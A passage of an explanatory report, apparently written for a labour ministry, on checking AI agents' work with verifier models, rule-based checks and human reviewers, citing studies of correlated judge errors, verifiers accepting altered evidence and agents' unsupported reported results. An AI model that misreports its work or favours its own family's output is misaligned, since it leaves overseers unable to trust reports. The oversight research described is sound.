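In two of its six failures, the system certified a bad attempt because its checks relied on files that the author had already changed. The ministry's equivalent would be testing the 4 percent against a payroll file that the agent had cleaned wrongly. In two other failures, the system read one instruction too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

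It also rejected a program that the benchmark had passed. The program had to calculate a property of small matrices (grids of numbers), and the benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that the program got wrong.

Sun and colleagues also let a working agent consult the verifier before finishing. The agent's successes rose from 8 to 11 of 12 advanced mathematics problems from FrontierMath, from 63 to 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, and from 37 to 45 of 50 CyberGym tasks, which involve triggering known software flaws. The work took about ten times as long. The unaided agent did not get the same extra time, so some of the gain may reflect more effort. Each agent also tried each task only once.

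### A verifier that checks its own findings

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks each of its own findings before using it, because an investigator can misread a log as easily as an author can. Sauron starts from a list of criteria, such as "the saved total matches the retrieved account data", and the author's final response, files and log.

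1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. An investigator searches the files and log for each group. Each query returns only a short extract, which keeps the cost down.
3. The investigator submits each finding with the exact place where it found the evidence.
4. A separate step retrieves the content at that place. A program compares exact values, and findings that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the finding and the extract.
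5. The system accepts a verdict only if confirmed findings support it, and saves them as a receipt. A criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

In one example, an agent reported that it had updated a user's savings report. Sauron compared the saved report with the agent's log and found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. Each number looked plausible alone, so finding the error required comparing them.

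The first test used 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97 percent of the unmet criteria with 94 percent precision. Gandalf, an earlier verifier that inspects files but not logs, caught 94 percent with 90 percent precision. Sauron's run cost $298, or about 12 cents per criterion, and was 23 percent cheaper than Gandalf's. A person who needed 12 minutes per criterion would cost $13 for each one. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the criteria, which averaged 26 per task.

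Sanayei and colleagues then planted faults of 13 kinds in other tasks and paired each faulty version with a clean one, for 637 pairs.

| Verifier | What it examines | Recall | False alarm rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The author's response | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric with log | The response and the full log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Archipelago | Files before and after | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |
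| Gandalf | Files | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Gandalf with log | Files and the full log | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Sauron | Files and log, in short extracts | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |

Without the log, the first, third and fourth verifiers could hardly tell faulty work from clean work, because many faults left traces only in the log. When the researchers removed parts of Sauron, hiding the log lowered its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.15. Turning off Sauron's check on its own findings lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 percent. A ministry would probably gain more from getting the contractor's logs than from buying the most elaborate verifier.

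The 97 percent is probably a best case because the team that built Sauron also planted the faults. On TRAIL, a collection of 148 logs in which people had marked 841 real errors, Sauron found 73 percent of the marked places in logs of general research tasks and 43 percent in logs of software repairs. It identified both the right place and the right kind of error only 44 percent of the time in the research logs and 10 percent in the software logs. It still did better than the two verifiers it was compared with, at about twice their cost.

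An evidence-gathering verifier also needs to be able to abstain when its evidence is insufficient. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does this when checking whether an agent completed a task on a phone or computer. On Android tasks it reached a verdict in 82 percent of cases and was right in 95 percent of those. It accepted 8 percent of failed attempts, compared with 15 percent for a model that judged the recorded evidence in a single pass. On desktop tasks the figures were 14 and 28 percent. Some of the improvement arises because the researchers counted abstentions as rejections, and a ministry would still need somebody to decide those cases.

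### What independence can mean

A contractor that promises an independent check could mean any of these things:

- A different model family: the verifier comes from another developer than the model that did the work.
- Different training data: the two models learned from different material. A different brand does not ensure this, because developers use much of the same public text, and few disclose enough for a buyer to find out.
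- Different evidence: the verifier runs the program instead of reading the report, or compares the payroll results with tax records.
- No sight of the author's reasoning: the verifier works in a new session and sees only the finished product.
- A different organisation: the ministry, not the contractor, chooses the verifier, writes its instructions and sees every verdict. This removes the contractor's incentive to pass bad work, but if both organisations use the same model, they may still miss the same errors.

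Hiding the author's reasoning has had little measurable effect on reviews so far. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed them about equally well in a new session and in the original conversation. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models 16 research folders with and without the author's summary, and also detected no effect. Both tests are small, and a verifier that sees the expected answer may still copy it, so the ministry should keep withholding that answer.

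### What two verifiers miss together

Suppose that two verifiers each miss a share *p* of errors, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. An *r* of 0 means that one verifier's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and an *r* of 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each verifier misses 20 percent of errors, both miss 4 percent when *r* is 0 and 12 percent when *r* is 0.5. In a report with ten errors, one such verifier misses two on average. Adding a second reduces that to 0.4 if the two are independent, but only to 1.2 if *r* is 0.5.

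Measured correlations are far from zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label short pairs of sentences, for example by whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which would leave both of the verifiers above missing about 10 percent. For a panel of *k* judges, Kohli uses the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

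With nine judges and an *r* of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to 1/*r*, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member alone. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

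People disagreed on many of these sentence pairs, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But policy claims are often ambiguous too, so the result is still a good reason not to treat agreement among a panel of models as proof.

### Correlated errors in older and newer models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

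This 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not the *r* in the formula. It is most relevant to an author and its verifier, because a verifier that would have made the author's mistake itself will probably accept it. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models to grade other models. Each judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially models related to it.

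*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that make similar errors to their own. Nine judges graded answers from 39 models, and they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the right answers were known, Llama scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. The paper also found that models' errors became more similar as the models improved.

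Those models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

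In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether agents' work met set criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, and each model was wrong on 20 percent of criteria, the correlation between their errors (*r*) would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

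This is encouraging, but the overlap counts misses and false alarms together, and a buyer needs the correlation between misses alone. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to demand things the criteria did not require, while the other two models sometimes overlooked missing steps. A false alarm and a miss can never fall on the same item, so a strict model and a lenient one will show little overlap even if they miss many of the same errors.

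Pairing models that differ in strictness can still be useful. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families and found that using another family for the second check did not reduce shared errors. The gain came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a more decisive one, regardless of family. The test had only six set-ups, but it suggests that who developed two models is a poor guide to how much their errors differ.

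### Favouring one's own work

A model acting as a judge may also prefer its own work for reasons other than shared mistakes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Neither answer quality nor knowing which model had written the answer explained the difference.

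*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that leading models were more lenient towards models from their own family. Its judges decided whether each response was acceptable instead of ranking responses against each other, which may leave less room for taste. A judge can also rate its relatives highly because they are better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses the need to adjust for quality. A second judge regraded the submissions in *Into the Unknown*, but the sample was too small to settle whether judges favour their own family. Until there is better evidence, the ministry should ask verifiers to apply written criteria and avoid using a model as the only judge of its own family's work.

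### Independence against ability

A second verifier from outside helps only if it is good enough to find errors. When two verifiers miss different shares of errors, *p* and *q*, the share that both miss is

*p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the ministry's first verifier misses 20 percent of errors. Adding a strong related model that also misses 20 percent leaves 12 percent undetected if the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5. Adding a weaker, unrelated model that misses half of all errors leaves 10 percent undetected if its misses are fully independent of the first verifier's, but 14 percent if *r* is only 0.2. The weaker model is therefore the better choice only if its misses are almost completely independent, which seems to be true of few models.

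Song's experiment points in the same direction. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude. Much of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent of the errors, and the mixed pair's 57 percent was not significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, found only 20 to 24 percent alone, less than the 27 percent that Claude found on average in a new session.

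Claude did slightly better on its own code, while all the outside models did better on the tutorials. The material was in Korean, and the program that counted the errors found relied partly on Korean keywords. Most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

Larger or more expensive models are not always better verifiers either. One program in Yang and colleagues' folders wrongly divided the errors for each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. Claude Sonnet missed this mistake in all six attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku caught it every time but also raised a few false alarms on sound work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models checked proofs nearly as well as the leading models when run with several specialised sets of instructions.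 A government that wants to run an outside verifier on its own computers could try the same approach, although policy reports, unlike proofs, do not contain everything needed to check them.

### Two verifiers that accepted every altered file

Agreement between verifiers can be worthless even on simple faults. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied agents that change computer network settings. Before the system marks a job complete, a verifier model checks whether a file of observations from the network's devices shows that the change worked.

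The researchers took six valid files and made four altered versions of each. The first contained an outdated snapshot, the second attributed output to a command that was not on the approved list, the third included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. Two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every file three times. They accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones every time.

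A simple rule-based checker accepted the six intact files and rejected all 24 altered ones. Zhang and colleagues had written it for these four faults, so it would not detect a fifth. Both model verifiers were small and came from one company, and larger ones might have done better. But each of the four faults has a counterpart in the ministry's folder, such as a table from last year's payroll file or the contractor's summary in place of a run's actual output. Checking again with the same model, or with a related one, would have added confidence without catching any of these faults.

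The author's text can also sway a verifier. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* notes that AI reviewers have changed their scores when only a paper's wording changed.

### Measuring independence before buying

A ministry can measure how much a second verifier would add by giving both candidates the same set of known errors and recording which ones each misses. The correlation is

*r* = (share both miss − *p* × *q*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

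In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 of 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was 0.31, so these two models from different companies were only partly independent on this material.

The ministry can't skip the known errors and count how often the verifiers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods which estimate accuracy from agreement usually assume independent errors, which is what the ministry wants to test. If two models consistently make the same mistake, they won't disagree, and the mistake will go unnoticed.

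The test needs a fair number of errors. With 200 errors and verifiers that each miss 20 percent, an *r* of 0 would produce about 8 joint misses and an *r* of 0.5 about 24. With 50 errors, the expected counts would be 2 and 6, and random variation could easily hide the difference. If 5 percent of the claims in reports are wrong, finding 200 natural errors would mean checking 4,000 claims by hand, which would cost $52,000 at the earlier rates. Planting errors is much cheaper, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the set should include as many real errors as the ministry has on record.

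Some of these should be errors that the ministry's own agent made. If a verifier misses 20 percent of other models' errors but 35 percent of that agent's, it is a poor match for the agent, however well it scores overall. The ministry should also measure false alarms and report misses separately for each kind of error, because two verifiers may miss different errors in citations but the same errors in code.

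Vendors should have to disclose which model their product uses, since two competing products may run on the same one. The ministry should repeat the test when that model changes. It should judge candidates by the share of errors that both verifiers miss and the false alarms that both raise. A low correlation between verifiers is not enough, because a verifier that flagged claims at random would have a correlation of about zero with any other.

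## Dividing the checks among programs, models and people

A program can compare numbers for almost nothing and a model can judge a claim for cents, but a person's check costs about $13 at the rates used so far. If human time is the scarce resource, as Catalini and colleagues argue, people should check only what the cheaper methods leave in doubt. A cascade works this way, passing a case to a more expensive method only when the cheaper one leaves it in doubt. Its value depends mostly on the rule for deciding when to pass a case on.

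### When a case moves up

For the labour ministry's report, a cascade could have three levels:

| Level | What it checks | What moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Links, identifiers, arithmetic, numbers against the logs | Everything it does not reject, with any warnings attached |
| Model | Whether sources support claims and code matches the report | Claims it flags or cannot judge, and claims that would do serious harm if wrong |
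| Person | Whatever the model passes up | Nothing, because the person decides |

The program can reject a claim but shouldn't clear one, since each rule looks for only one kind of fault. The model does clear claims, and that is where the savings come from. The formula in *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on workflows with several AI agents, gives the average cost:

cost per claim = cost of the model's check + share passed up × cost of a person's check

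share passed up = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Here *b* is the base rate, *r* the model's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. With a base rate of 5 percent, recall of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the model escalates 13.5 percent of claims. If its check costs 12 cents, as Sauron's did, the average cost per claim is $0.12 + 0.135 × $13, or $1.88.

The drawback is that a person never sees a wrong claim the model clears. If the model flags 80 percent of errors and the person recognises 90 percent of those, the cascade catches 72 percent, less than either would catch alone.

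### VeriLoop: rules first, then a model

VeriLoop, which Yang and colleagues built to check research done by AI agents, combines rules that run in milliseconds with a model that reads the code, logs and report. The rules fall into three groups:

- Numbers: a figure with three or more decimals must appear in the logs with the same sign, allowing for rounding and percentages. If a table row names a log, the number must be in that log.
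- Code: a program reads each script without running it and looks for results typed in by hand, invented data that replaces missing data, and settings chosen by their score on the test data.
- Claims: a register records each claim's wording and evidence. The log must exist unchanged, the planned repeats and comparisons must be there, and nobody may reword the claim after the evidence arrives. Some of these checks rely on what the agent itself declares.

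Yang and colleagues tested the number and code rules on the 16 research folders mentioned earlier, which they froze so that every checker saw identical files. Nine folders were sound and seven were defective. Two of the defects arose naturally, and the researchers planted the other five. Each model reviewed every folder three times, and the table gives its majority verdict.

| Checker | Defective folders stopped | Sound folders blocked |
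|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Rules or Codex, either can block | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

Codex was the best reviewer, because Haiku raised a few false alarms in single reviews. The rules missed the wrong divisor described earlier and a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. They also stopped one of the five defective folders for the wrong reason. Its report gave a sales total of 720.591 instead of 720.587. When the researchers corrected the total, the rules still blocked the folder because it stated 28 other values in millions.

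The rules blocked two folders that were sound. In one, the report openly calculated a margin of error from logged counts, but the log did not contain the result. In the other, the report said "1.4598 percentage points below" where the log had −1.4598. Codex accepted both folders every time. On this sample, treating the rules' warnings as final added two false alarms to Codex's verdicts and caught no problems that Codex had missed.

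These results are weak evidence of how well the rules find errors. The researchers finished tuning the rules while looking at the same 16 folders, labelled the folders themselves and later changed one label from defective to sound. They then stopped changing the rules and ran them on 18 completed reports from new tasks. The rules wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers, but none of the 18 reports was defective, so the test could not measure recall.

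The rules did find real problems in three of seven published papers by another AI research system. The seven papers contained 184 decimals, of which 32 were missing from the logs. All 32 were in those three papers, and the researchers judged 25 of them to be unsupported results. One paper reported a score of up to 0.1226, although no log contained a score above 0.0693.

Yang and colleagues recommend letting the code rules block a report and passing number warnings to the model as evidence. This is sensible because a missing number often has an innocent explanation, while a result typed in by hand seldom does. A ministry would also need to extend the number rule, which skips figures with fewer than three decimal places, such as "4 percent".

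### Solving the 200-claim example

In the earlier example of 200 claims with 10 errors, the screen flags 8 wrong claims and 19 correct ones. Checking those 27 takes 5.4 hours and costs $351, compared with 40 hours and $2,600 for checking all 200. Two errors remain among the 173 unflagged claims.

A stricter screen would catch more errors but flag more sound claims. Suppose that a stricter setting raises recall to 90 percent and the false alarm rate to 30 percent. If the screen itself costs almost nothing and the person recognises every error they look at, the best setting depends on the harm an average missed error does:

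| Setting | Claims a person checks | Cost | Errors missed | Cheapest if a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | $0 | 10 | Less than $44 |
| Original screen | 27 | $351 | 2 | $44 to $507 |
| Stricter screen | 66 | $858 | 1 | $507 to $1,742 |
| A person checks everything | 200 | $2,600 | 0 | More than $1,742 |

Without a screen, full checking by hand was worthwhile when the average missed error did more than $260 of harm. Adding a screen raises that threshold to almost seven times as much.

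The ministry can do better by setting the threshold claim by claim. A person should check a claim when

probability that it is wrong × harm if it is wrong > $13

A claim that the original screen did not flag still has about a 1.2 percent chance (2 in 173) of being wrong. Checking it is worth the $13 if an error would do more than about $1,125 of harm. A person should therefore check the 4 percent figure in the summary even if the screen does not flag it, but can skip an unflagged page number.

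### What a real cascade saved

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade of two models on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The cheap model, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. It cost $0.05 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, but Jev wrongly accepted 23 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 14 percent for Astra.

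When Jev decided the claims on which its confidence was high and passed the other 30 percent to Astra, checking cost $2.92 per thousand claims, and 19 percent of unsupported claims were wrongly accepted. Accuracy was slightly better when claims were passed on because of Jev's low confidence than when they were picked at random, but the difference was too small to confirm with a sample of 495 claims.

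The $6 saved per thousand claims hardly matters to a ministry, because people's time costs so much more. By the paper's counts, Astra wrongly flagged about 27 percent of supported claims and Jev about 18 percent. In a thousand claims with 50 errors, Astra would catch four or five more errors than Jev but wrongly flag about 80 more supported claims. Reviewing Astra's additional flags would cost about $1,100. A ministry should therefore compare verifiers by the errors they miss and the human work they create.

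The experiment also shows why a threshold needs testing on fresh claims. The cascade appeared to cost $1.62 per thousand claims instead of $2.92, and to be 1.7 points more accurate, when Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring. Across a thousand repeated fits, the procedure for choosing the threshold mostly switched between two settings, one that sent 17 percent of claims to the next stage and one that sent 65 percent.

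### Sampling the claims nobody flagged

A ministry that looks only at flagged claims cannot tell how many errors its screen misses. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) demonstrated this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using maths problems whose answers they knew but hid from the verifier. A small model answered each problem, a verifier accepted or rejected the answer, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections of its rejected answers, which made the model worse. Throughout the retraining, the share of wrong answers delivered to users was about 3 percent as judged by the verifier, but the true share ranged from 14 to 32 percent.

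This was a single training run on school maths, so the exact rates will not apply elsewhere. But any monitoring figure from the verifier leaves out the errors it can't detect.

The remedy is a random check of unflagged claims. In the 200-claim report, checking 30 of the 173 takes another 6 hours and costs $390. It has about a 32 percent chance of finding at least one of the two remaining errors:

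1 − (143/173 × 142/172) = 0.32

Checking a sample of the unflagged claims costs more than $1,100 per error found, compared with $44 for the flagged claims. The sample is meant to show whether the screen works. If the screen had missed ten errors instead of two, a sample of the same size would include at least one of them 86 percent of the time. The ministry should pool samples from many reports, because finding no errors in 30 claims is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10 percent.

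*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used such a sample to check AI answers about heart disease. A practising doctor, who did not see the system's verdicts, reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. The researchers estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. They also checked every claim the system had flagged and found that only about half were real errors. Without these two checks, they would have overstated how many errors the system caught and assumed that it missed none.

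Their system rewrote the claims it flagged, and 35 percent of the real errors left in the final answers came from those rewrites. A ministry should therefore send rewritten claims back through the cascade.

### Correcting a model's estimate of the error rate

A ministry may also want to know what share of all the claims it receives is wrong, for example to compare contractors. A model can judge every claim, but its false alarms distort the total. People judge more accurately but can check only a sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to combine the two, called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an error rate, it works like this:

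estimate = share wrong in the human sample + *w* × (share flagged among all claims − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 claims in a year and the model flags 13.5 percent of them. A person checks 400 random claims and finds that 24 are wrong, or 6 percent. The model had flagged 60 of the 400, or 15 percent, so the sample happened to contain more suspicious claims than usual. The original method sets *w* to 1:

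6.0 + (13.5 − 15.0) = 4.5 percent

A later version, PPI++, uses the data to choose how much weight, *w*, to give the model. With the example screen's recall and false alarm rate, the best *w* is about 0.27, and the estimate is 5.6 percent.

The choice of weight matters because a poor verifier can make the estimate worse. At the example's rates, the human sample alone has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. Setting *w* to 1 widens it to about 3. The tuned weight narrows it to 1.9, the same improvement as checking 95 more claims by hand, which would cost about $1,200.

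A verifier that matched Sauron's results on planted faults (97 percent recall and a 2 percent false alarm rate) would make the 400 human checks as informative as about 1,150. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses a similar correction and likewise finds that it beats human checking alone only under some conditions.

### Letting a verifier abstain

A model can also decline to judge the claims it is unsure about. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show how to set the cut-off for a chosen error level:

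1. Collect claims with known answers, and record the model's verdict and its uncertainty about each one.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the verdicts the model would give and how many would be wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for luck in the sample.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off whose limit is still below the chosen level.

If one of the model's 100 verdicts is wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is 4.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. If two are wrong, the limit is 6.2 percent, so a ministry that tolerates 5 percent would need a stricter cut-off. In Badshah and colleagues' system, a model that is uncertain searches the web and judges again. If it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. They tested this with small models on general-knowledge questions, without the human step.

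The chosen error level has to be well below the base rate, or a model that approved everything would meet it. A target error rate of 1 percent among approved claims would require at least 299 error-free approvals in the labelled set, and checking those by hand would cost about $3,900.

Abstention also depends on whether the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, it did to some extent. Among the 35 percent of claims where Jev was most confident, it let through only 2 percent of the unsupported ones. But *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that on prose without a reference answer, every model it tested was confident but did little better than chance.

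Errors can exceed the promised level even when the documents have not changed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeatedly split four datasets at random into labelled examples and test cases. The promised level should have held in at least 90 percent of runs. With one set of models, the paper's own method met it in 95, 52, 93 and 79 percent of runs on the four datasets. Chance variation in the test cases may explain part of the shortfall, but probably not a rate as low as 52 percent.

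### When the documents change

Both methods assume that the claims people labelled are a random sample of the claims the ministry applies the result to. A threshold set on last year's employment evaluations may fail on housing forecasts, scanned annexes or reports in another language. The assumption also fails if staff label whichever claims look interesting, or if what they find early determines what they check next. Some newer versions of prediction-powered inference allow for that kind of selection, but they need a record of how staff chose each claim.

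An upgrade to the agent can also invalidate the threshold. When Rajput and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used larger models to answer the problems, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepted rose from 12 percent for the smallest model to 55 percent for one of the largest. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. A stronger verifier accepted about 5 percent of a mid-sized model's wrong answers to harder problems, but it also rejected some correct answers. It rejected 46 percent of all the model's answers when 39 percent were wrong.

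The ministry should therefore label a new random sample whenever the agent, the verifier or the type of document changes. It should also label a small sample every month, in case a supplier changes something without notice.

### How people perform as checkers

The calculations above assume that a person recognises every error they look at. Experiments suggest that people miss some, and what they see on the screen makes a large difference to how many they miss.

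In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's accuracy and acceptance rates.

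| What the person saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 60% | 2% |

The overall accuracy figures are so close that the differences could be due to chance, but they don't show how often people accepted wrong answers. Those who read the AI's explanation accepted more than half of them. They also worked fastest and felt just as sure of their judgements as the other groups.

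If these rates applied to the 200-claim report, the screen would send eight of the ten errors to the person and miss the other two. The person would accept about five of the eight after reading an explanation, or one or two after reading passages. Including the two that the screen missed, about seven errors would remain if the person read explanations, and three or four if the person read passages.

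The test was unfavorable to explanations. Its participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. But an agent defending its own report would produce much the same kind of text.

When answers summarised or combined several points, as most policy claims do, people with the full article did better than those with an explanation, and probably better than those with passages.

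Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a way to divide fact-checking between an AI and people at Google DeepMind. The AI judged 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers 50 times each, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. It was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people's votes were right 71 percent of the time and the AI 61 percent. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

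The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages made people more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and did not measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help when the AI was wrong. With only search results and quotations, combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

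This took more than 20 minutes of human work per sentence, because people with that help rated about 15 sentences an hour and each verdict combined five or six ratings. At $65 an hour, the 280 sentences would cost nearly $7,000, or roughly $100 for each additional correct verdict. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

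In a later round, the same pool of people had become more accurate without help. The quotations no longer improved their work, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence made it worse. A ministry therefore can't assume a screen design that helps new staff will still help them a year later.

People over-rely on AI partly because correcting it takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which over-reliance fell when people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The ministry could have its checkers record a verdict on each flagged claim before they see the model's reasons.

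AI help doesn't always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own, but the reviews took as long as before because the doctors were still responsible for every statement. An official who signs the ministry's report is in the same position unless the ministry formally agrees that they don't have to recheck every claim the screen has cleared.

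People also notice claims that software overlooks. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with several AI tools, taking about four minutes per verdict. Of the 161 claims they marked, the software had detected 88, and they added the other 73 themselves. In a cascade, a claim that the software fails to extract doesn't get checked.

### Which display lets a person decide fastest

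The most useful experiment would compare ways of showing evidence to the officials and analysts who do this work, using claims from real government reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about single AI suggestions also apply to work that agents do on their own. For a claim from a source, the displays could include the best passages, the full document opened at the right page, and the strongest evidence for and against the claim. For a calculated number, they could include the line of code and the run that produced it.

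The test should measure time per claim, errors missed and sound claims rejected, because overall accuracy may not reveal that a display makes people accept almost everything. Each display should also have a version that hides the model's verdict until the person has answered. The test should run for months, since Jain and colleagues found that the effects changed with practice.

The cost of comparing two displays depends heavily on how many of the test claims are wrong. Researchers need about 290 judgements of wrong claims per display to distinguish one where people miss 20 percent of errors from one where they miss 30 percent. If 30 percent of the claims are wrong, as in Irons and colleagues' study, each display requires about 970 claims and $12,600 of checking time. At a more realistic error rate of 5 percent, each requires 5,800 claims and about $75,000 of checking time.

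The cheaper test could give the wrong answer, because people who find an error in every third claim may stay more alert than people who find one in every 20 claims. Researchers could compare all the displays at the higher error rate and then retest the best two at 5 percent.

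## Measuring how good a verifier is

A ministry choosing a verifier needs to know how many errors the verifier misses and how many sound claims it flags. The ministry can't measure this on ordinary reports, because nobody knows which of their claims are wrong. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of faulty data taken from scientific papers, likewise notes that recall, the share of errors caught, can't be measured directly on real data without labels. The ministry therefore needs a test set of documents whose errors are known.

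### Building a test set

1. Collect documents, preferably newer than the training data of every model under test.
2. Plant errors in copies of them, or find errors that are already there.
3. Label each error with its place, type and seriousness, and have a second person confirm it.
4. Hide the labels and run the verifier on faulty and clean copies.
5. Count the errors it finds and the sound claims it flags.

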